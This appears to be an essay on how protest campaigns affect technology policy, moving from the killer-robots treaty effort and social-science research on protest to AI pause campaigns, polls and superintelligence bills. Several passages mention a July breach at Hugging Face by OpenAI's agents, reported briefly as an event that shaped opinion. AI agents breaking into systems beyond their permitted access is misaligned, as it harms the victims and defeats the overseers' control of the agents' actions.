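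Local authorities can still stop a test. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously against letting University of Washington researchers continue spraying salt water from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, although the city's own consultants had found no significant health risk. Tennessee and Florida have since banned geoengineering. Some supporters of those laws believe that aircraft are already spraying the public with chemicals, so the bans had little to do with the Saami Council's arguments.

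### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

An autonomous weapon uses sensor data instead of human input to select targets and apply force to them, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The soldier who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone whose remote pilot picks every target does not count as autonomous, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

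A group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Several founders, including Jody Williams, had worked on the campaign against landmines, with which she shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. They copied that campaign's method, in which organisations in many countries agree on one demand, supply diplomats with research and look for friendly governments to lead the negotiations. The coalition has more than 300 member groups, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Its members work mostly through meetings with diplomats and officials, which makes it more like ControlAI than PauseAI.

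The landmine campaigners could bring people who had lost legs to meet the diplomats. In 2013 the new campaign had no such victims, so it relied on a frightening name and on arguments about the future. It did have a precedent in the 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people, which governments adopted before armies had put the weapons into general use.

The campaign first wanted a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It now asks for a narrower ban on weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and for restrictions on other autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in the laws of war, proposes much the same. This version would allow the automatic guns that many warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. The original wording could have covered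 those guns, and no major navy would have given them up.

People disagree about whether a ban would still be pre-emptive. Experts say there is no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use (IBTimes UK, *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*). Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Both claims may be honest, because an outsider who sees a drone's wreckage can't tell whether a person approved its last attack. Armies in Ukraine and the Middle East already use software for parts of an attack, and the campaign has less time to secure a pre-emptive ban than it had in 2013.

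### The votes in the General Assembly

The campaign has had its best results in the United Nations General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, and the full Assembly votes on it some weeks later.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Main request |
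|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | a report on countries' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | informal talks in New York, open to every country |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | finish the elements of an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | usually votes in December | negotiate an agreement |

The committee's figures for 2023 come from the United Nations. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from the campaign's own reports, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2026 count comes from Excélsior. The full Assembly's figures come from the UN General Assembly's record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), a United Nations summary of the 2024 session, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60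 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

Support has barely changed in four years, but the resolutions have become more demanding. The 2024 resolution led to the New York talks, which *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) described as a way to advance slow negotiations. Keeping the support of more than 150 countries as the text became firmer each year is a diplomatic gain. Small changes in the vote count matter less. In 2023, for example, support fell by 12 votes and opposition by one between the committee and the full Assembly, mainly because fewer countries voted.

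The more important change was in the position of the United States, which voted for the first resolution but by 2025 had joined Russia, Israel and North Korea in voting against. Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) listed Russia, India, Belarus and Mali as the four opponents of the first resolution. China abstained in both 2025 and 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted by Excélsior, calls China's position calculated ambiguity, since China says it will support a binding agreement once conditions are ripe.

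General Assembly resolutions are not binding. A country with no plans to build autonomous weapons risks nothing by voting for a resolution on them, just as Americans risked nothing by voting for a nuclear freeze in 1982.

### The consensus rule

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member countries. Its separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal. EU voting rules similarly let five governments block new GM crops, which helped the campaigners, but in the Geneva talks the power to block helps the countries that are building the weapons.

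In September 2026 nearly 130 countries gave the campaign some reason for hope by agreeing on a text that defined autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The countries left open whether any eventual rules would be binding. In October the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, while the campaign and the Red Cross wanted governments to finish a binding treaty within one year.

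The convention holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other country supported the demand. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that governments start negotiating rules, and most countries present wanted a binding protocol.

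Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened the proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but he gives the drafts in detail. By Thursday evening the delegates had put every operative part of the text in square brackets to mark it as disputed. From Friday, supporters of a treaty gave up phrase after phrase to win over Russia and the United States. They replaced a "protocol" with an "instrument" that had binding and non-binding parts. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, governments would still "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words, and by half past three they had been removed. The conference agreed that governments would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years.

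The word "elaborate" leaves open whether the result will have legal force, and a group of government experts will recommend what kind of instrument it should be. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has campaigned against both autonomous weapons and superintelligence, complained that governments had agreed only to keep talking, "for the 14th year".

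Nakamitsu is right that the new mandate goes further than the old one, because the experts now have to draft something. But Russia or the United States can refuse any binding draft in 2028 as easily as in 2026, and neither has suggested it will change its position.

Accounts differ on who else resisted. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan and others as opponents of a binding law. NPR, as quoted by IBTimes UK, counted France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a timetable for negotiating one. Officials may have said different things in different meetings, or supported a protocol only if its terms were loose. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had at least looked for a text that everyone could accept. The Americans also said that Trump and Xi Jinping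 had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week, but would not commit to a treaty.

### A treaty without Russia and the United States

Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules should now negotiate outside the convention. The landmine campaigners did this after the convention produced only weak limits on mines in 1996. Canada invited willing governments to write a ban, and they finished it within about a year. Governments banned cluster munitions in the same way in 2008. The convention has not banned a weapon since it banned blinding lasers in 1995. It did add a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, which Antena 3 overlooks when it says the convention has produced no new weapons law for 30 years.

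A separate treaty would avoid the veto, but it would not bind countries that refused to sign. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, though it still discouraged the use and sale of mines, partly by making them disreputable. That pressure weakens when a country feels threatened. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

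Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatize than landmines, which many generals thought they could do without. Generals expect autonomy to matter more in future wars, because a drone that needs no radio link to a pilot keeps working when the enemy jams radio signals. A treaty would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but the same drone can be autonomous or remotely controlled depending on its software.

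### Easy targets and hard ones

Opponents of SCoPEx stopped a flight about five weeks after they wrote their letter, whereas the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has worked for more than 13 years without getting a treaty. Much of the difference comes from whom they had to persuade. The Swedish Space Corporation could cancel the launch by itself and lost little more than one customer, but an effective weapons treaty needs the consent of governments that believe the weapons could save their soldiers or win a war.

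The geoengineering campaigners' victory was also smaller. They stopped one flight and perhaps one research project, but anyone with a balloon and some sulphur dioxide could still attempt geoengineering. A treaty that included the major military powers would cover most of the countries able to build advanced autonomous weapons, which is why those powers resist it.

In William Gamson's terms, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has won a good deal of acceptance but few new advantages. The UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and Pope Leo XIV all want rules close to the ones it proposes. It probably helped put autonomous weapons on the agenda, since the convention's members agreed to discuss them within months of its launch. But Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called for national moratoria the same spring the campaign launched, so governments might have taken up the subject without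 it. The United States had also already issued a policy in November 2012 that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons.

Anthropic or OpenAI could cancel a frontier training run on its own, as the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the SCoPEx flight, though it would lose far more money. Its rivals could still go ahead, as Make Sunsets did. But few companies can pay for frontier training, whereas a balloon costs very little, so campaigners would have fewer rivals to persuade. Most of those companies are in the United States and China, and a treaty to restrain them would need the support of a government that voted against negotiating rules for autonomous weapons in 2026 and another that abstained.

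## What research has measured about the influence of protest

The organisers of Harvard's balloon flight called it off about five weeks after the Saami Council wrote its letter, but nobody can observe what they would have done without the letter. To estimate the effect of protest despite this problem, some social scientists compare dozens of campaigns, and others study cases in which chance, such as the weather, affected how many people protested. Most of their work is about wages, civil rights and the overthrow of governments, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

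### Gamson's 53 groups

For *The Strategy of Social Protest*, William Gamson drew a random sample of 53 groups that had challenged American employers, officials or other opponents between 1800 and 1945. *What Works?* (Fuller, 2005), a review of research on nonviolent action, reports that 49% of them won most or all of the new advantages they sought. Gamson found that the rate varied greatly with what a group wanted and how it was organised.

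| Groups in Gamson's sample | Number | Won new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to remove or replace their opponent | 16 | 6% |
| Had more limited aims | 37 | 68% |
| Bureaucratic (a charter, a membership list, several levels of hierarchy) | 24 | 62% |
| Not bureaucratic | 29 | 38% |
| Centralised leadership | 28 | 64% |
| Decentralised | 25 | 32% |
| Used violence | 8 | 75% |
| Suffered violence without fighting back | 7 | 0% |
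| Neither | 38 | 53% |

The success of the violent groups is weak evidence that violence works. There were only eight of them, and Gamson thought they fought because they were already growing and expected to win. The groups that were attacked and didn't fight back may have failed because they were already weak, since opponents prefer to attack weak groups.

Gamson published his data, so other researchers could test his conclusions with methods that weigh several characteristics at once. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, confirmed that groups trying to replace or destroy their opponents usually failed. They also found that groups with many strong allies did better than groups that fought alone, and that a group's use of violence hardly helped predict its success. Frey and colleagues (1992) reanalyzed the data and again found that limited aims helped and internal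 splits hurt.

Jack Goldstone objected more fundamentally. He found that organisation and tactics made no difference, and that groups tended to win during national crises whatever they had done before. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) describes the long argument that followed and lists other complaints about the sample. Trade unions made up much of it, and one group's victory may have helped another, so the 53 groups are not independent tests.

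Gamson's result about limited aims has held up best. Stop AI's permanent ban would end the main business of companies such as OpenAI, which makes its aim similar to those of the 16 groups in Gamson's sample that sought to remove their opponents. PauseAI would let the companies keep selling their existing products. But Gamson's sample ends in 1945, and a union asking for higher pay is not much like a group asking for an international treaty.

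### Rain on Tax Day

Large protests tend to happen where many people already agree with the protesters, so a district that votes their way after big rallies might have done so anyway. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and three other economists found a way to separate the effect of rallies from the effect of existing support. They studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due.

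Rain keeps some people at home, and it falls on liberal and conservative places alike. The economists therefore compared counties that had the same usual chance of rain in April but different weather on the day of the Tea Party rallies. Where it stayed dry, more people attended, local Tea Party groups were stronger afterwards, and Republicans did better in the 2010 congressional elections. Each additional protester led to between 7 and 14 additional Republican votes. Members of Congress from districts with larger rallies also voted more conservatively.

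The estimate of 14 voters per extra marcher reflects more than the rallies' immediate effect, because they launched the movement and people who met there went on to recruit others for a year and a half. An extra marcher at a group's tenth protest probably matters less. The estimate also depends on the assumption that rain affected the vote only through the rallies. Because a storm covers many counties at once, the data contain fewer independent comparisons than the number of counties suggests.

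The Tea Party also had help that few movements get. A cable news channel promoted its rallies, and its supporters could vote for Republican candidates who shared their aims. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons studied 14 American movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects from gun control to immigration. The protests produced a great deal of online activity, but only the wave that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, which was far larger than most of the others, produced a measurable change in opinion or voting. On that evidence, AI marches of a few hundred people are unlikely to have changed how anyone votes.

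### Peaceful and violent protest

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow compared peaceful and violent protests by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. In counties near peaceful protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Protests in which the demonstrators started the violence had the opposite effect. After these protests, newspapers wrote less about rights and more about riots, and the public became more concerned with order.

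Wasow also used rain to estimate how riots affected the 1968 election. Riots broke out in many cities in the days after Martin Luther King was murdered that April, but they were less common where it was raining. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. Richard Nixon won the popular vote by less than one percentage point, so Wasow thinks the riots probably decided the election. The range is wide, though, and the riots' influence could have been minor or very large.

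Studies of violent protest have found mixed effects. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riots, residents became more willing to vote for spending on public schools. In England, the Swing riots appear to have helped the parliamentary reformers. According to Giugni, violent strikes were less successful than peaceful ones in Italy and the United States but more successful in France. Fuller reports that during the Vietnam War, violence by demonstrators was followed by more votes for peace in Congress but fewer votes on the war overall.

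Nonviolent disruption has a better record than violence, but its effect depends on the target. Fuller describes a study by Cress and Snow of homeless people's organisations in America. Disruption helped where a group had allies on the city council but the city had no agency for the homeless. Where there were already both allies and an agency, tactics made no difference. Other research suggests that disruption can alienate officials who were already sympathetic.

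Wasow found that peaceful protest had the most effect when the police or white mobs attacked the protesters, because the attacks made national news. At Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI, the police only wrote citations and cut a chain. Fuller wrote in 2005 that American civil disobedience had become so scripted that nobody knew whether it achieved anything. She added that researchers knew very little about when fasting works. That is still a fair description of the evidence on hunger strikes like Guido Reichstadter's.

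### When radicals help moderates

In the early 1960s, new civil rights groups began holding sit-ins, and donations to the older and more cautious National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) rose tenfold over several years. The sociologist Herbert Haines explained this as a positive radical flank effect, in which white donors and officials who had thought the NAACP extreme now preferred it to the newer groups. But the whole country was paying more attention to civil rights in those years, so some of the money would probably have come anyway.

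Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how radical groups affect support for moderate ones in two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also read about a second group in the same movement that used radical tactics such as destroying property. The moderate group was the same in every version, but people supported it more when they had also read about the group with radical tactics. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. If the result carries over to AI, Stop AI's blockades may help PauseAI more than Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban does.

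Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same effect after a real protest. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on several days. The researchers surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, which took no part, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group, and a United Nations climate summit was in the news at the same time.

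Neither study shows that radicals help the cause as a whole. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people who read about extreme tactics became less supportive of the movement that used them. A survey in Spain happened to be under way in 2016 when riots broke out in Barcelona over the eviction of squatters. Support for the 15-M movement, which had campaigned peacefully against austerity, then fell by about 12 percentage points.

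These results are compatible if radicals' effect on how people see moderates depends on whether people can tell the two apart. The experiments described two separate groups, and most British adults already knew Friends of the Earth. The Barcelona rioters did not belong to a separate, named organisation. Very few people know enough about AI campaigns to tell PauseAI and Stop AI apart, so PauseAI is more likely than Friends of the Earth was to be blamed for radicals' actions. PauseAI's American branch was probably wise to say publicly that the two groups do not work together.

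Chenoweth and Schock (2017) examined 106 largely nonviolent campaigns in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* and found no benefit from armed groups fighting for the same cause. If anything, the armed groups did harm, because fewer ordinary people took part. Ozden and Glover, in *What makes a protest movement successful*, rate the evidence for a nonviolent radical flank as weaker than the evidence for large numbers and nonviolence. In an interview published by the Commons Library, one expert said that radical flanks sometimes help and sometimes don't, so nobody should cite the effect to justify violence.

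### The 3.5% rule

Activists often say that a campaign cannot fail once 3.5% of the population takes part. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who with Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 attempts between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Their main result, reported in Common Dreams' *The More Violence, the Less Revolution* (2012), was that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people.

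Few campaigns have become so large, so a perfect record among them is limited evidence. If 20 campaigns passed the threshold and all won, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 14%. Chenoweth has since identified two exceptions, a revolt in Brunei in 1962 and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011. According to Waging Nonviolence, Chenoweth and others say the rule describes the past and does not predict the future. The rule may also partly reverse cause and effect, since people are more willing to join a protest when the government already looks likely to fall.

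Extinction Rebellion adopted the rule anyway, and PauseAI UK uses similar reasoning in hoping for a march of a million people. But Chenoweth told the Harvard Gazette that the decisive step in the campaigns studied was usually getting soldiers, officials, business leaders or state media to stop cooperating with the government. OpenAI does not depend on the public's obedience, so it could keep its computers running even if 12 million people refused to cooperate with it. It does depend on its engineers, and a few hundred of them refusing to work could disrupt the company more than a very large march.

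A technology campaign also wants one policy from a government that will stay in office, and winning it can take far less or far more than 3.5% of the population. A letter from four organisations succeeded against SCoPEx. In 1982, nearly 11 million Americans, almost 5% of the population, voted for a nuclear freeze, but it never happened. Voting takes less effort than joining an uprising, but the comparison shows that a participation threshold is a poor guide to whether a campaign can win a policy that also needs Soviet consent.

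### Can anyone stop a technology?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that useful technologies always spread. For "general purpose technologies" such as electricity, which find uses throughout the economy, he writes that "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire resisted the printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out foreign inventions for almost 300 years, but both gave in. Suleyman thinks nuclear weapons may be an exception because they are hard to build.

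Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replied that these examples partly support the other side, because a delay of 300 years, or even ten, might be all that AI campaigners need. He also thought electricity was a poor comparison. Individual inventors developed many of the older technologies, whereas a few rich companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. The small number of companies makes AI easier to control, but their wealth and the rivalry give opponents of regulation more money and a patriotic argument.

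Harrison looked instead for technologies with similar commercial or military value that people had restrained after protests. For each he estimated protest's counterfactual influence.

| Outcome | Estimated influence, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's stronger climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to approvals of GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's turn towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
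| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear exit, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's turn | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. Friends of the Earth organised boycotts of products containing them, and British aerosol makers dropped their opposition to regulation. But the chemical company DuPont had also realised that it could profit from selling substitutes, so Harrison gave the protesters little credit for the international rules. In Kazakhstan, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11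 of 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. After independence, American money and technical help did much to persuade Kazakhstan to give up its nuclear weapons.

Harrison's estimates are higher for decisions that one government or university could take alone than for treaties. That is plausible, but the estimates are personal judgements made after two to five hours of reading on each case. Some of that reading was hasty, since he dates the Saami Council's letter a year too late. His highest estimate, that Extinction Rebellion brought Britain's 2050 target for net zero emissions forward by one to three years, looks generous because the government had asked its climate advisers about such a target in October 2018, before the group first blocked London's bridges.

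Harrison originally calculated influence as 100% minus the chance that the technology would have been restrained anyway. A commenter pointed out that this assumes restraint was certain once people protested, which it may not have been. If protest raised the chance of a ban from 40% to 60%, its influence was 20 percentage points, but the original formula gives 60. Harrison corrected the definition, but if he kept the ranges he had calculated with the old one, they are too high.

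Another reader noticed the opposite bias. Once protesters have stopped a technology, people tend to decide that it would never have worked and give the protest no credit. That may be true of individual cases, but Harrison's list, like his study of GM crops, leaves out the protests that failed.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied disputes over AI itself. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", then added cases from the news and two earlier academic collections, for a total of 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones taught them nothing new, ending with 43.

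People challenging an organisation seemed to do better when the harm was concrete, when they could trace it to someone's decision, when they had allies and publicity, and when the organisation had an easy alternative. In 2020, for example, an algorithm lowered almost 40% of English students' A-level grades, and after protests the government went back to teachers' assessments within days.

The fourth factor was whether anyone could enforce a decision. Authors who sued Anthropic for training on pirated books won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion, while the facial recognition company Clearview AI has largely avoided paying €95.7 million in European fines because it has no office in Europe. The last factor was how people framed the dispute. Teachers in Houston won a settlement after arguing that the secrecy of the formula used to rate their work denied them a fair process.

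Two protests at Google show why publicity may not be enough. In 2018, employees got the company to abandon Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Employees later protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, but its terms did not allow Google to withdraw, and the work continued.

The study classed both the 2023 pause letter and the hunger strike at Anthropic as having a symbolic outcome or none. Pi and colleagues say the letter failed because most of the harm it warned about lay in the future and its demand threatened the industry's whole commercial plan. In such cases, they suggest first collecting evidence and winning procedural rights. This advice is sensible for most disputes, but people who think the first serious harm could be extinction can't wait for it to happen, so they would have to rely on evidence from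 smaller incidents, such as the breach at Hugging Face.

The 43 cases are not a random sample, so they cannot give a success rate. The five factors also come from the same cases they are supposed to explain. Testing whether the factors matter would require using them to predict the outcomes of new disputes.

### Testing the message

No experiment seems to have tested how the public reacts to AI protests. There is better evidence about the effect of one of their messages, that AI threatens humanity. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. Every group was much more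 worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is evidence against the DAIR Institute's complaint that talk of superintelligence distracts from what AI companies are doing now, at least among the public. But the participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, and they were free to worry about both dangers, whereas a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them.

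## What the AI campaigns have changed so far

By November 2026 most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, legislators in Washington and London had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and OpenAI and Anthropic had briefly paused parts of their work. PauseAI and Stop AI had campaigned for changes of this kind. Other causes included campaigning by lobbyists, famous scientists and the companies' own employees, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. The protesters deserve credit only where they probably added to the effect of these other causes.

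### Public opinion

In early September 2026, the polling company Data for Progress asked about 1,300 likely voters whether they supported the bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with 63% of Republicans in support. The question described both a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the poll doesn't measure support for either one alone.

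Fewer people chose a pause when pollsters also gave them a reason to continue. That month, Politico commissioned a survey in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States in which people could say either that AI is already advanced enough and needs a pause, or that companies should keep building more powerful models for their benefits. In each country 45% to 51% chose the pause and 31% to 40% chose to continue, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that very few Americans wanted AI to stop completely, and that most thought the country had to develop it faster than China. Roughly half the public therefore supports PauseAI's demand, but few people want anything like Stop AI's permanent ban on general-purpose models.

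A majority of Americans favored caution about AI before most of the protests took place. In September 2023, four months after PauseAI began, 63% wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. Three years later, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* found that 55% thought slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, but the results give no sign that three years of campaigning changed many minds.

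In a poll question that Reuters and Ipsos have asked repeatedly since March 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277, chance alone could produce a three-point rise. If the increase was real, news about AI companies is a better explanation than protest. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, and 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about the companies. By comparison, the San Francisco march on 17 September drew dozens of people.

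Over a longer period, opinion seems to have become more hostile. Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* cited a Quinnipiac poll from before the July breach in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good. In November, two-thirds of voters said the same in NBC's exit poll, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Exit polls only cover voters, so part of the difference may come from who answered. The breach and the local fights over data centres came between the two polls, and far more people heard about them than about any march for a pause.

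AI is still not the issue that decides most votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their choice. But voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and about nine in ten named government corruption. When they had to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

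PauseAI's central fear, human extinction, is also less common than other worries about AI. In an October poll reported by The Pulse of NH (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*), 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, 65% a high risk to jobs and 73% a high risk of AI hacking secure computers. There is no evidence so far that protests for a pause have changed national opinion.

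### State laws and campaign money

California and New York have passed the best-known American laws on frontier AI. California's, written by state senator Scott Wiener, became law in September 2025. New York's, written by assemblyman Alex Bores, became law that December and takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither limits how powerful a model may be. Developers can therefore keep training larger models, which PauseAI wants to stop.

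Three lobbying non-profits, including the youth-led Encode, sponsored the California bill, and Anthropic endorsed it. Opponents of such laws also organised. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that Meta started a political committee partly to fight state AI regulation. A larger network, Leading the Future, wants a light federal law to replace state rules. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026).

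Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, its first big target, when he ran for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June. A rival network, Public First, had spent $15 million to support him. Public First wants stricter regulation, and about half of its money came from Anthropic. NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI, and neither wants a pause.

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates in the November elections, and 10 of them won, including Wiener. Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 won, but many of its candidates were in safe seats, so its higher success rate is poor evidence of what voters think. It also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor-elect of Florida, but he then came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose. Both networks had largely stopped advertising by the autumn. *AI Money Went Looking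 for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

Democrats won control of Congress, and some of the winners had campaigned against AI companies and data centres. Casar called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But The Straits Times' *US midterms* pointed out that the president's party usually loses midterm elections, and that living costs and the war in Iran had angered voters. Democrats would probably have done well without the AI issue.

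Calls from PauseAI's supporters may have helped a state bill advance, but nobody has shown that they changed a vote. Lobbyists and donors played a much more visible part in both the laws and the elections.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

The clearest case of a campaign influencing a bill is in Britain, where ControlAI wrote one. By May 2026 the group had published its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, prepared with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. It would prohibit developing superintelligence in Britain, restrict systems that might lead to it, and commit the government to seek an international ban. The draft was written before the breach at Hugging Face, so the breach cannot have prompted it.

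ControlAI had spent nearly two years building support in Parliament. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), an assessment that recommends funding the group, says that about three staff collected 125 signatures from members of both houses in 16 months. That is about 31 signatures per staff member per year. The group also helped bring about two debates in the House of Lords. In one, in January, Lord Hunt asked the government about an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

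More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill, but his government refused, saying that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government was still considering narrower measures on national security. It also rejected a "kill switch", a power to shut down AI systems in an emergency, which ControlAI had supported through an amendment to another bill. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November but was unlikely to go much further, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

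Maxime Fournes and Matilda da Rui of PauseAI had argued that even after a good briefing, politicians do nothing until voters raise the subject. ControlAI's success is some evidence against this, since it found more than 100 supporters in Parliament while marches in London drew a few hundred people at most. But politicians risk very little by signing. Ministers, who would have to confront the industry, have refused, as Fournes and da Rui would expect.

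In the United States, Sanders announced his bill with Casar on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), companies could not train, modify or fine-tune any system above 10^25 operations during the pause, or release one that they had not yet released. The bill would also ban what Casar called "AI building AI", and some offences would carry up to 20 years in prison.

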